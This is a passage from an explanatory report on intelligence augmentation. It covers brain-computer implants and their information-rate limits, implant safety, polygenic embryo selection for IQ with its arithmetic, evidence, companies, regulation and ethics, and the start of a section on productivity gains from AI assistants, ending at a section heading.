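The older BrainGate trials, which began in 2004, use a stiff grid of 96 electrodes called NeuroPort. Synchron's Stentrode, a mesh tube with 16 electrodes, avoids opening the skull by travelling through the jugular vein to a large vein beside the motor cortex, as the clinical review *Brain-computer interface* describes. Patients have used it at home for daily communication, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Saves Lives*. The operation is easier, but the Stentrode picks up much less detail because it has fewer electrodes and they stay outside the brain tissue.

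Paradromics, a company in Texas, instead makes a dense implant that goes into the brain. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports a transfer rate above 200 bits per second, more than 20 times the rate Neuralink first reported. That figure comes from tests in animals and measures how much information the device can collect from the brain. A user would still have to decide what to communicate, so the figure is a poor guide to how fast anyone could write or control a computer with the device.

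Non-surgical devices are far less accurate. A team including researchers at Meta recorded 35 healthy volunteers as they typed sentences they had briefly memorised, and trained a program to reconstruct the text from their brain activity. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* that the program got 29% of characters wrong on average with magnetic recordings. If the errors fell at random, fewer than 20% of five-letter words would be fully correct. The error rate with magnetic recordings ranged from 18% for the best volunteer to 47% for the worst, and the average with electrodes on the scalp was 65%, according to Frontier's *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity* (2026). The magnetic scanners are large and normally stand in shielded rooms. The volunteers were also typing on a real keyboard, and their finger movements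 gave the program a strong signal to detect.

The signal is weaker without movement. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (Jain, 2026) used about 49 hours of scalp recordings from one person silently reading some 240,000 words. A program identified the words better than chance and kept improving with more data. One person's results cannot show how well this would work for others, and identifying words better than chance is far from producing readable text.

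The most heavily funded non-surgical project is Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It raised $250 million in January 2026 with OpenAI's backing, according to Glia's *Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Merge plans to use ultrasound and molecules that interact with nerve cells instead of electrodes in brain tissue. Used alone, ultrasound usually detects changes in blood flow, which lag behind nerve activity by a second or more, too slow to follow speech or typing as it happens.

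People can already buy headbands that record brain waves. In *The brain is overrated, part 2*, the neuroscientists Cohen and Halassa (2026) argue that the companies that make them mostly want to measure the mind, and that other signals from the body often do this better than brain waves.

### Would a faster connection make healthy people smarter?

Musk notes that people already depend on phones and computers for much of their thinking, but that information comes in quickly through the eyes and goes out slowly through the fingers and voice. He argues that if an implant removed that delay, people could work with computers almost as if the machines were part of their own minds, and keep up with AI. In 2024 he predicted that implants would beat existing speed records by orders of magnitude within years, and mentioned rates of 100 bits per second. Contrary Research, which studies companies for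 investors, reports that Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for cognitive or physical enhancement once the technology is proven safe.

One test of this idea is the speed of ordinary communication. Letters in English are partly predictable. For example, "q" is almost always followed by "u". In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that each letter carries about one bit of new information. At five characters a word, 12 words a minute is one character, or about one bit, per second.

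| Activity | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing with an implant | 22 | 1.8 |
| Speaking with the Davis implant | 32 | 2.7 |
| Typing at an ordinary speed | 40 | 3.3 |
| Typing very fast | 120 | 10 |
| Talking | 150 | 12.5 |
| Reading silently | 240 | 20 |

The cursor scores are not directly comparable with these figures, because the grid test is scored as if every square were equally likely. If the same rate held, someone who scores 8 bits per second on the grid could choose about 1.6 letters a second on a 33-key keyboard. That is 19 words a minute, or about 1.6 bits per second of English at roughly one bit per letter.

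At 100 bits per second, a person would produce 1,200 words a minute, eight times as fast as talking. Few people could think of things to say at that speed. If a report takes ten hours to write and typing accounts for one of them, a perfect brain–computer interface would cut the job only to nine hours, because the rest are spent reading, working out what is true and deciding how to put it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar objection in *Superintelligence* (2014). He pointed out that the eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and that a large area of the brain has evolved to interpret them. Sending more data would not help people think or learn faster unless the parts of the brain that interpret it improved too. He also thought healthy people could get most of the benefits from ordinary screens and keyboards, at far less risk than surgery.

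*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology, estimates the limit by calculating how much information people handle per second in tasks ranging from typing to video games. In blindfolded Rubik's cube solving, for example, a champion studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. The cube has about 43 billion billion arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits, which gives a rate of about 12 bits per second. Most other tasks also came out near 10 bits per second, although the senses take in around a billion. Zheng and Meister predict that a person with a Neuralink implant would communicate at about the same 10 bits per second, and suggest that a telephone would do just as well.

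Their estimate covers only deliberate choices, and the brain handles far more information when it keeps someone upright on a bicycle. The result for reading also depends on how many bits each letter is assumed to carry. But even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of three, thought would still be much closer to the speed of talking than to the speeds Musk has in mind.

In *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere*, Serruya (2026) reaches the same conclusion by comparing species. Humans differ from chimpanzees in the amount of circuitry between the senses and the muscles, not in having better eyes or faster fingers. A better connection to the outside would leave that circuitry unchanged. Serruya, a neurologist who also works for the company Neurodelphus, compares improving the connection to adding USB ports to a computer without changing its processor.

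Defenders of the idea can reply that words are a poor measure of thought. A person can picture a face or a machine part in a moment but need several minutes to describe it, so a device that read the picture directly could save a lot of time. To do that, it would have to read thoughts that the person has not turned into movements. A device could also remove the few seconds it takes to look something up, and people might then check facts they now guess at. This benefit is small, and a phone already provides most of it.

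### Why thoughts are harder to read than movements

The neuroscientist Ignacio Saez explains the difficulty in *The emerging field of cognitive brain–computer interfaces* (2026; summarised in Neuroscience News' *How Closed-Loop BCIs Will Treat Depression, Anxiety, and PTSD*). The brain controls movement from a compact, well-mapped area, and that area's activity pattern is fairly stable over time. Attention, memory and emotion involve many regions at once, and the networks connecting those regions change from moment to moment, so the same signal can mean different things in different situations.

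Training a decoder is also harder for thoughts than for movement. A researcher who asks someone to move a cursor to the right knows which movement the decoder should detect. Nobody can check from outside exactly what a person was thinking, so the decoder has much less reliable examples to learn from.

A study of chronic pain gives an idea of the current accuracy. *Decoding Chronic Pain States from Distributed Intracranial Recordings* (2026) followed six patients who had electrodes in dozens of brain areas and repeatedly rated their pain. Given one moment of high pain and one of low pain, the typical patient's decoder would identify the high one 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The useful signals were spread across the brain and differed greatly between patients, so a decoder trained on one person would probably not work on another. Telling high pain from low pain is also far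 simpler than decoding a complex thought, such as someone's idea for a bridge.

More electrodes might help, but nobody knows how much. An essay published by Paradromics, which sells the high-density approach, acknowledges that researchers have not yet been able to test whether decoding mood benefits from the fine detail that helps decode movement. Saez expects the first cognitive devices to treat illness, for example by detecting the start of a depressive episode and stimulating the brain to interrupt it.

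### Connecting neurons to neurons

In a LessWrong forum post surveying ways to amplify intelligence, the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen agrees that connecting a brain to a computer has no obvious route to much better problem-solving, because programmers do not know how to write code whose output would be useful to neurons. He suggests connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue instead. Electrodes would record from neurons in one area and pass the signals by wire to neurons in another. Neurons already rearrange their connections in response to the signals they receive, so the brain might learn to use the new links without anyone decoding the signals.

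He bases his case partly on anatomy. Long-distance nerve fibres, the white matter, make up about half the volume of the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's. These fibres use a lot of space and energy, which suggests that communication between distant areas matters a great deal for thinking. Artificial wires carry signals faster and take up less room.

The obstacle is the number of connections. Benson-Tilsen estimates that a major effect would need over a million, while current implants provide fewer than 10,000. His figure is a guess that no experiment supports, but it is not extravagant, since about 200 million fibres join the two halves of the brain. A Neuralink implant has roughly 1,000 electrodes, so reaching a million would take about 1,000 implants. Electrodes also tend to kill neurons where they enter, so adding more could damage the tissue they are supposed to help.

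Serruya has proposed an experiment that would test part of the idea. Researchers would connect outside modules to the brains of patients who already have electrodes in place for epilepsy surgery. Some modules would only pass signals along, and others would also process them. If passing signals along restored a lost ability, missing connections would be the cause of the loss. If only the processing helped, extra connections would not be enough. Because the experiment concerns damaged brains, a positive result would not prove that extra connections improve a healthy one.

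Benson-Tilsen thinks a link between two people's brains might need only about a hundredth as many connections as a link within one brain, which would put it close to what current implants can provide. He doubts it would greatly change the kinds of problems people can solve. Another difficulty, raised by Bostrom, is that each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, so one person's signal for "justice" would need translating before another person's brain could use it. Two brains might learn to translate for each other over time, as the two halves of one brain do, but the halves have the advantage of developing together.

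The existing experiments are much more limited. In 2013 Rajesh Rao at the University of Washington imagined moving his hand while watching a video game. Electrodes on his scalp detected this, and a magnetic pulse then made the finger of a colleague in another building press the fire button. The link carried one yes-or-no signal at a time.

### What is known about long-term safety

*Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) collects the evidence on people who have lived with implants. The largest set comes from BrainGate, whose researchers followed 14 people for a combined 12,203 days (about 33 years) and recorded 68 device-related problems, six of them serious. About half were skin irritation and similar changes, mostly where a connector came through the scalp, a problem that a fully implanted device like Neuralink's avoids.

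None of the 14 had a deep infection from the device that required a hospital stay, intravenous antibiotics or removal of the device. That is encouraging, but if the true risk were as high as one in five, a group of 14 would still have no such infections about 4% of the time. There is even less evidence on Synchron's approach. Doctors implanted its device in four people, who took drugs to prevent clots, and found no blocked veins after a year.

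Some damage to the device may go unnoticed while it is in use. Researchers examined 980 electrodes removed from three people after 2.6 to 5.8 years and found damage to the coatings, insulation and tips. Scans cannot show changes this small in a living person, and the electrical tests that doctors use instead tracked the damage better in some types of electrode than in others. A weaker signal also doesn't prove that the brain is injured, because the electronics or software can also weaken it.

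Devices that send signals into the brain add another risk. In a study of five people who received stimulation for 2 to 10 years in the brain area that handles touch, the current needed to produce a sensation rose by an average of 3.67 microamps a year. Participants also had 53 sensations that continued after stimulation stopped. Most lasted less than ten seconds, one lasted over nine minutes, and none was painful. The researchers used short, closely supervised sessions, whereas an artificial connection between brain areas would have to run for most of the day.

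People can also come to depend on a device that later stops working for them. A woman in Utrecht with ALS used an implant at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of them it was the only way she could start a conversation. Her control of it eventually became too unreliable for her to use it, although engineers found no fault in the device.

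## Choosing embryos by genetic score for intelligence

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from, and since 2025 American companies have offered to rank them by predicted intelligence. Research by one of these companies implies that the top-ranked of five embryos would average about 5.5 IQ points more than one picked at random. Allowing for embryos that never lead to a birth could cut that to about 3 points. Nobody has measured the adult IQ of anyone chosen this way. Gains of 15 points or more would require making human eggs in the laboratory or correctly editing a hundred or more genetic variants, and biologists can't yet do either.

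Embryo selection affects only which of a couple's possible children is born and, unlike a drug or an implant, does not alter anyone's mind.

### From a few cells to a score

In IVF, a woman takes hormones for several weeks so that many eggs mature at once. A doctor removes the eggs in a minor operation, and laboratory staff fertilise them and grow the embryos for a few days. The staff can then take 5 to 10 cells from the part of each embryo that will become the placenta and read their DNA. Clinics have done this for decades to find extra chromosomes and single-gene diseases such as cystic fibrosis, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*.

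Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, nearly all with tiny effects. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. A polygenic score adds up the estimated effects of the variants one person carries. For example, if people do 0.1 points better on average for each copy of variant A and 0.05 points worse for each copy of variant B, someone with two copies of A and one of B gets a score of 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. A real score does this for up to several million variants.

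A variant can count towards the score without affecting the brain. If such a variant happens to be common in a region with good schools, the people who carry it will do better on tests. Sasha Gusev, a statistical geneticist, explains in The Infinitesimal's *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* that researchers have become good, but not perfect, at removing these false links. Parents' genes can also influence how they bring up their children, so part of a person's score may reflect the home they grew up in.

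These links help a score predict differences between strangers but not between one couple's embryos, which would all have the same parents and much the same home. Choosing embryos therefore depends on the within-family effect, which is how well the score predicts differences between siblings. Each child inherits a random half of each parent's genes, so comparing siblings is close to a natural experiment.

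### The arithmetic of choosing

The average gain from the top-ranked embryo, compared with a random one, is

15 × E(n) × δ × √½ IQ points.

E(n) is the average value of the largest of *n* random draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (SD) of 1. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The formula includes √½, about 0.71, because siblings' scores vary less than strangers' scores. Only half of the genetic variance in a population is within families, and a little less if people tend to have children with partners of similar intelligence. The within-family effect, δ, is how many SDs a child's intelligence rises, relative to their siblings, for each SD the score rises. Multiplying by 15 converts SDs to IQ points.

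Researchers at Herasight, a company that sells these scores, estimate δ at 0.448. The highest-scoring of five embryos should score about 1.16 × 0.71 = 0.82 SD above the couple's average. Its predicted intelligence is 0.82 × 0.448 = 0.37 SD higher, or 5.5 IQ points. With ten embryos the predicted gain is 7.3 points, and both gains would be smaller with a less predictive score.

| Source of the estimate | δ | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
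|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herasight, two samples combined and corrected for test error | 0.448 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| Gusev's ceiling for any score of this type | 0.374 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Herasight, British siblings, before the correction | 0.355 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Earlier public score cited by Gusev | 0.221 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

Each additional embryo adds less than the one before. With Herasight's score, choosing from ten embryos instead of having only one adds 7.3 IQ points, but another 7 or 8 points would take about 1,000 embryos. Few couples get even ten. A typical IVF cycle produces about five, according to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis on the writer Gwern Branwen's website.

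The table's figures also apply only if the chosen embryo becomes a child, and many don't. Suppose each embryo transferred to the womb has an even chance of leading to a birth, and a couple with five embryos tries them in order from the highest score to the lowest. The embryos' predicted IQs, relative to the couple's average, are +5.5, +2.4, 0, −2.4 and −5.5. Half of these couples would have a child from the first embryo, a quarter from the second, an eighth from the third and so on. Among those who have a child, the average gain is 3.1 points. With ten embryos, it is 5.3.

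Real patients may gain less, because many people who use IVF have fertility problems and end up with few usable embryos. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* models two groups of actual patients, accounting for losses to abnormal chromosomes, freezing, failed implantation and miscarriage. The best score available in 2016 would have added about 3 IQ points with ten embryos to choose from, but only 0.39 and 0.68 points in the two groups. The gain is proportional to δ, so Herasight's score would raise those figures to roughly 1 and 1.7 points.

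Parents also learn little about one child from an average gain. If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5 and δ is 0.448, the sibling with the higher genetic score in a pair would have the higher IQ about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Herasight's sibling study

The evidence for δ = 0.448 comes from *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), which Herasight's researchers published in April. They built their score from other published genetic studies and from the DNA and test results of volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health database. They left out volunteers who had a sibling in the database so that they could test the score on people whose data they hadn't used to build it.

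The main test used 4,642 pairs of siblings of European ancestry who had taken a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning. Among people in general, a genetic score 1 SD higher went with a test result 0.406 SD higher. Between siblings, the difference was 0.355 SD, or 88% as large. Most of the score's predictive power therefore seems to come from the child's own genes rather than family background.

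The researchers then corrected for measurement error in the test, which has only 13 questions and takes a few minutes. When people take it twice, their results correlate at only 0.607, so some of the difference between two siblings' results is luck, which no genetic score can predict. The standard correction divides the effect by the square root of this correlation, which raises it from 0.355 to 0.456 (0.355 ÷ √0.607).

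This kind of correction is reasonable, because an embryo's genes affect its future ability, not whether the person will have a bad day on a particular test. But it estimates how well the score would predict a perfectly reliable version of the same short test, which is not quite the same as general intelligence. The researchers therefore estimated general intelligence from eight tests that UK Biobank participants had taken, and obtained a very similar figure of 0.439.

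They repeated the sibling comparison in 736 American pairs aged 9 and 10, who had taken a longer set of tests. After correction, the effect was 0.408. Combining the two samples gave 0.448, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.40 to 0.50. That interval corresponds to a gain of 4.9 to 6.1 IQ points from choosing the best of five embryos.

Among siblings, a score 1 SD higher also predicted 0.15 SD more education and 0.10 SD more family income, but no clear difference in happiness or job satisfaction. The best of five embryos would typically score only 0.82 SD above their average, so its expected advantage in income is less than 0.1 SD.

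Nobody outside Herasight can check how the company built its score. The journal's three reviewers initially asked for full details of the algorithm, but the researchers refused because Herasight sells the score. Two reviewers accepted this, and the third strongly recommended rejecting the paper. The editors published it with a note acknowledging that nobody can independently verify how well the score predicts intelligence, although other findings can be checked. Herasight paid for the study, and all the researchers work for the company and own shares in it. An associate editor of the journal is a consultant for Herasight, but according to the note he took no part in the decision.

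The researchers also tested a score that other scientists could rebuild from published results. They report that it supports their general conclusions, but it doesn't confirm the 0.448. The best check would be for independent scientists to apply Herasight's score to siblings whose test results the company has never seen. Herasight's researchers mention a recent study of another sample, *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* by Lin, Procopio and colleagues, which found a larger drop in predictive accuracy when moving from strangers to siblings.

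### How high the ceiling is

In an influential early critique, published in 2019, Karavani and colleagues calculated the expected gain using the mathematics of animal breeding and checked the results against data from large families. They concluded that selection for traits such as IQ has limited value, and found that each extra embryo adds less than the one before. Their reasoning matches the formula above, so the disagreement since then has been mostly about δ.

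In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* (The Infinitesimal), Gusev estimates the most that any score of this type could achieve. A large sibling study by Howe and colleagues (2022) suggested that common genetic variants explain about 14% of IQ variation within families. A perfect score would therefore have a δ of √0.14, or 0.374, and using it to choose from ten embryos would add about 6 points. He notes that a person's IQ result typically changes by 8 points on a retest a month later.

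Herasight's correlation of 0.448 is above this supposed maximum, but it is corrected for test error and Gusev's 14% is not. Before the correction, Herasight's score explains 12.6% of the variance (0.355²), just under his ceiling. If the tests behind his figure were as unreliable as UK Biobank's, the corrected ceiling would be about 23%, or a gain of nearly 8 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the limit at 9 points because it starts from studies of unrelated people, in whom common variants seem to explain 33% or more.

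The estimates of the ceiling are closer than they first appear, and all are below 10 points. Herasight's figure is a little suspicious because it implies that the company has already captured about 90% of what Gusev considers possible, and genetic scores usually fall well short of their ceiling. Either the score is unusually good, Howe and colleagues' estimate is too low, or Herasight's is too high.

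Gusev also worries that scientists don't fully understand what these scores measure. In 2022 Young and colleagues used UK Biobank to separate the effects of a child's own variants from the associations with variants that only the parents carried. For cognitive ability the two were negatively correlated (−0.59), meaning that variants that raised ability in children who inherited them tended to be associated with lower ability in children who didn't. UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier and better educated than average, which can produce a false correlation, but a simulation of this problem gave only −0.26. Gusev suspects hidden errors that could distort the scores, and doesn't conclude that genes really act in opposite directions in parents and children.

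The sibling comparison is a good answer to much of this, because it measures how well the finished score distinguishes between siblings, however it was built. Young, whose work critics had often cited, later disclosed that he had been working with Herasight, and endorsed its research. Astral Codex Ten treats this as a reason to trust the company, but it also gives a leading expert on the problem a stake in the answer.

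### Other ancestries and other traits

Most of the people in genetic databases have European ancestry, so the scores are less accurate for everyone else. Many variants in a score have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited with a nearby variant that does, and those pairings differ between populations. Herasight's researchers found that their score kept 89% of its effect in Hispanic American children, 66% in African American children and 59% in East Asian American children, though the last figure is uncertain because it comes from only 136 children. If the same losses apply between siblings, the best of five embryos would gain about 3.6 points for an African American couple, instead of 5.5.

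Selecting for intelligence might also change other traits, because one variant can affect several. Some variants linked to higher intelligence are also linked to a higher risk of anorexia. Herasight's researchers checked 20 psychological traits in the American children for such side effects. Higher scores were associated with fewer ADHD symptoms, fewer psychotic-like experiences and better sleep, but not with more autistic traits. However, this analysis compared children from different families, so family background could explain some of the pattern. The children were also only 9 or 10, too young for most cases of anorexia or schizophrenia to have appeared.

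The company's study of 19 diseases in British siblings avoids the first problem. People with higher scores tended to have a lower risk of most of the diseases, but only the link with high blood pressure was statistically significant after correcting for the number of diseases tested. The sample included 461 people with Alzheimer's disease, too few to show whether the score affects it.

Astral Codex Ten argues that the worry about side effects is exaggerated. Parents don't usually regret having a clever child because of a slightly higher risk of anorexia, and selection only picks from combinations of genes the couple could have produced anyway. That also makes Algernon's law, the idea that evolution would already have found any easy gain, a weak objection to choosing among ordinary embryos. It applies more strongly to methods that would push people far outside the normal range.

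### Proposals for much larger gains

*Embryo Selection For Intelligence* predicts that the gain from ordinary selection will stay below half a standard deviation, or about 7 IQ points. It focuses more on methods that would get past the limit of five or ten embryos. The table gives the essay's rough estimates from about 2016.

| Method | Estimated cost | Claimed gain |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing from a few IVF embryos | $1,000 to $5,000, plus IVF | Less than 15 points |
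| Choosing from hundreds of embryos from lab-made eggs | $5,000 to more than $100,000 | 15 to 30 points in practice |
| Several rounds of selection in the laboratory | $1 million to $100 million | Many times 15 points |
| Editing embryos | Less than $10,000 | No known limit |
| Building a whole genome from chemicals | $30 million to $1 billion | The most that genes allow |

The simplest step would be to make more eggs. In vitro gametogenesis would turn skin cells back into stem cells, which can become other kinds of cell, and then grow those into eggs. A woman could have hundreds of embryos without the hormones or the operation. With 500 embryos and δ = 0.448, the formula gives a gain of about 14 points. Failed transfers would also matter much less, since the second and third embryos would score nearly as high as the first. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight calls the technique a priority, according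 to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos*. Most of the progress has been in mice and rats, and nobody has shown that an egg made this way from human cells can produce a healthy baby.

Iterated embryo selection would go further. Scientists would choose the highest-scoring embryos, turn their cells into new eggs and sperm, combine those into new embryos and choose again, without any pregnancy in between. If each round added 7 points, six rounds would add 42. Biologists would need to turn human embryo cells into stem cells, then into eggs or sperm, and then into new embryos, reliably and many times, without damage building up. The score would also get less accurate with each round, as reshuffling separated the harmless marker variants from the ones that affect the brain. The evidence for these scores comes from people in the ordinary range of ability, so nobody knows whether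 adding 60 points' worth of favourable variants would produce a person 60 points more intelligent, or even a healthy one. According to the essay, the embryos would probably cost too much to make for each couple, so parents might have to accept a child who is not genetically theirs.

Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly, so it would not require many embryos. As a simplified example, suppose intelligence depended on 10,000 variants with equal effects, each found on half of the chromosomes in the population, and together they explained 35% of the differences between people. Changing one copy of one variant would then add about 0.13 points, so a gain of 15 points would need about 120 successful changes. Scientists would have to know which variants cause differences in intelligence, whereas a polygenic score needs only variants that predict them. They would also have to make all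 the changes in the embryo's first cells without cutting the DNA in the wrong places. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, twins in whom he had tried to change a single gene. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

Some enthusiasts hope to edit genes in the brains of living adults instead. They would need to get the editing tools past the barrier that protects the brain and into a large share of its roughly 86 billion neurons, without provoking a dangerous immune reaction. The benefit is also uncertain, because many of the relevant variants probably act while the brain is growing, and editing them later may not make up for that, just as iodised salt in adulthood can't undo the effects of a deficiency in the womb. The same edits would therefore probably raise intelligence less in an adult than in an embryo, but no experiment has shown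 how much less.

### What companies sell

Genomic Prediction, which screens embryos for disease risks, announced the first baby chosen by polygenic score in 2021. Orchid, which entered the market in 2023, reads the embryo's whole genome. According to Astral Codex Ten, both refused to offer selection for traits such as height or IQ. Two other companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, offer selection for intelligence. Nucleus launched its embryo service in June 2025, and Herasight began operating publicly soon afterwards.

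The predictions are expensive. Nucleus charged $5,999 at its launch, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. Testing the embryos cost extra, and Genomic Prediction charged $3,250 to test five. Herasight's service costs about $50,000, which is the top of the market according to *Parents Are Paying $50,000 to Pick Their Babies’ Eye Color and IQ* (Small, 2026). IVF adds about $15,000 per cycle in the United States, and some couples need several cycles.

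Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that even Herasight's price is worth paying for parents who already need IVF. He values an extra IQ point at $670 a year in salary, so a gain of 6 points is worth about $160,000 over a 40-year career. Allowing for failed transfers, the gain falls to 3 points, worth about $80,000. The calculation treats a dollar earned in 2070 as equal to a dollar today and assumes that the link between IQ and pay in the general population is entirely causal. Alexander discloses a conflict of interest, having used Orchid and Herasight for his own embryos and begun the post at Herasight's request.

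Companies' claims have varied widely. According to Faster, Please!'s *Why 'great genes' matter for the American economy*, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that current models explained 5% to 10% of cognitive differences and that selecting embryos with them might add 3 or 4 points. This is close to the formula's estimate of 2.8 to 3.9 points for five embryos. Herasight at first advertised about 6 points for five embryos and 9 for twenty. In September 2026 Nucleus announced a new model, with an average difference of 14.3 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* points out that this is the wrong comparison for parents, because they would not otherwise have chosen the lowest-scoring embryo. Compared with an average embryo, Nucleus's own method gives a gain of 7.2 points, almost the same as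 Herasight's.

On 11 September the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulator, recommended that Nucleus change or drop several claims. It concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) lists disease risk, height and eye colour among the other predictions whose accuracy the company had overstated. Herasight had accused Nucleus of exaggeration a year earlier. Nucleus had implied that its ADHD score, which used just 12 variants, explained more of the variation in ADHD than the best published score, which uses 2.3 million.

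Demand seems to be growing anyway. In its press release *Fertility Institute of Hawaii Joins Nucleus IVF+ Network*, Nucleus Genomics reported partner clinics in California, New York, India and the Middle East, and a waiting list of more than 3,000 patients.

### Where it is legal

The United States has no specific rules on which traits parents may select for. *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, by Martschenko and Trejo, says that Britain, Germany and France ban choosing embryos by polygenic score, but that the bans have loopholes. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that couples in Britain were using a loophole to rank their embryos by IQ, height and health. Such bans are hard to enforce because a company needs only a file of genetic data to calculate a score, and a couple can send that file abroad.

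Professional bodies oppose selection even where the law allows it. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine stated that there is not yet enough evidence of benefit and safety to offer patients polygenic screening of embryos, and that choosing traits such as intelligence is outside the scope of reproductive medicine. Its opinion does not bind clinics. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) reports that professional organisations call the companies' promises premature and reckless, and that scientists are divided.

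### Eugenics and parental choice

Eugenics was a movement to improve the human population by controlling who had children. In the first half of the twentieth century, governments in the United States, Germany, Sweden and elsewhere sterilised people they considered unfit, often against their will and sometimes because they had scored low on an intelligence test. Critics see embryo selection for IQ as a return to the idea behind those policies, that some people are genetically better than others.

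Martschenko and Trejo worry most about how people would treat one another. Parents might expect too much of a child they had selected, and selected people might look for partners who had also been selected. Others might treat people who weren't selected as genetically inferior, even if the difference were only a few IQ points. They note that people have often used genetic claims to justify racism. The Society for Psychiatric Genetics similarly warns that screening embryos for psychiatric conditions could increase the stigma of having such a condition. Alexander replies that the same argument would rule out every medical treatment.

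Defenders answer that the old eugenics was wrong because it was coercive, and that no government is involved when a couple chooses among its own embryos. The philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in 2001 that parents have a moral reason to choose the child they expect to have the best life. Defenders add that parents already try to make their children more intelligent through food, books and schools, and that the law lets them have children with whomever they like. They also argue that the child has little ground for complaint, since that child would not exist if the parents had chosen differently.

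This defence works well against a comparison with forced sterilisation, but parents can face social pressure even when the state doesn't coerce them. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, accuses companies such as Herasight of pushing parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. If many families in a school or social circle used selection, others might feel that they had to go through IVF, with its hormones, surgery and expense, to keep up. That pressure is weak for now because only 2% to 3% of American babies are born through IVF.

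The state could also become involved without forcing anyone. Healthier children would cost public health systems less, and Alexander writes that "the government should be begging people to select embryos." If a government paid for selection, officials would have to decide which predictions to cover, and would again be judging which traits are worth having. Limiting public money to serious diseases would avoid most of that problem, but would leave selection for intelligence to couples who can pay for it themselves.

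## What AI assistants add to work while they are in use

An AI assistant works within minutes, needs no surgery and often costs little or nothing. On one typical office task, an assistant raised people's scores by about 1 SD, compared with about 0.2 SD for a stimulant drug on laboratory tests. The tool does part of the work, so the gain is in assisted performance. On many tasks tested, the AI also does better alone than a person does with its help, so it is hard to call the result a gain in the person's ability.

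### An office task in Argentina

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 worked on a short business problem between September and November 2025. Each person read an email from a fictional boss about trouble at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop, with an attached report that gave all the information they needed in text, a chart and a table. They had to write a reply that answered three questions about the cause and proposed a solution. Good replies earned gift cards worth up to about $18.

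A random half of the participants could use a chat assistant that ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and already had the report. The researchers compared less educated participants, who had a high school diploma and at most the first half of a further qualification, with more educated ones, who had gone beyond that. An AI program graded each reply ten times, mostly on content and partly on writing. Two economics students who didn't know who had used the assistant graded a tenth of the replies by hand, and their marks correlated with the program's at above 0.9.

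The table shows average scores, measured in SDs from the average of less educated people without the assistant.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business task, without AI | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Business task, with AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Follow-up questions, people who never had AI | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Follow-up questions, people who had just used AI | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

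The assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations for the less educated and 0.83 for the more educated. If scores follow a bell curve, the average less educated person with the assistant did better than about 89% of less educated people without it, and also better than the average more educated person without it. The gap between the groups shrank by three quarters, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

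These figures probably understate how much the assistant helped the people who used it. About a fifth of the less educated people who were offered it never used it, and the researchers suspect that 11% of those who weren't offered it secretly used another AI, so the offer raised AI use by only about 70 percentage points. If the whole 1.24 SD gain came from using AI, the effect on users was roughly 1.24 ÷ 0.70, or 1.8 SD.

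The chat logs show that people sent about three messages on average, and two thirds asked the assistant to write the reply. In 64% of cases they pasted its text into their answer in full. The less educated were 10 percentage points more likely to do so, while the more educated gave more detailed instructions and more often mixed the assistant's text with their own. Cruces and colleagues think this helps explain why a small gap remained.

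Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without the assistant, including one that asked them to explain its cause to the boss. Among less educated participants, those who had used AI did slightly better than those who hadn't. More educated participants did about the same either way. Because the questions came immediately after the task and covered the same material, they tested what people had taken in, not whether they could solve a new problem.

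### Who gains most

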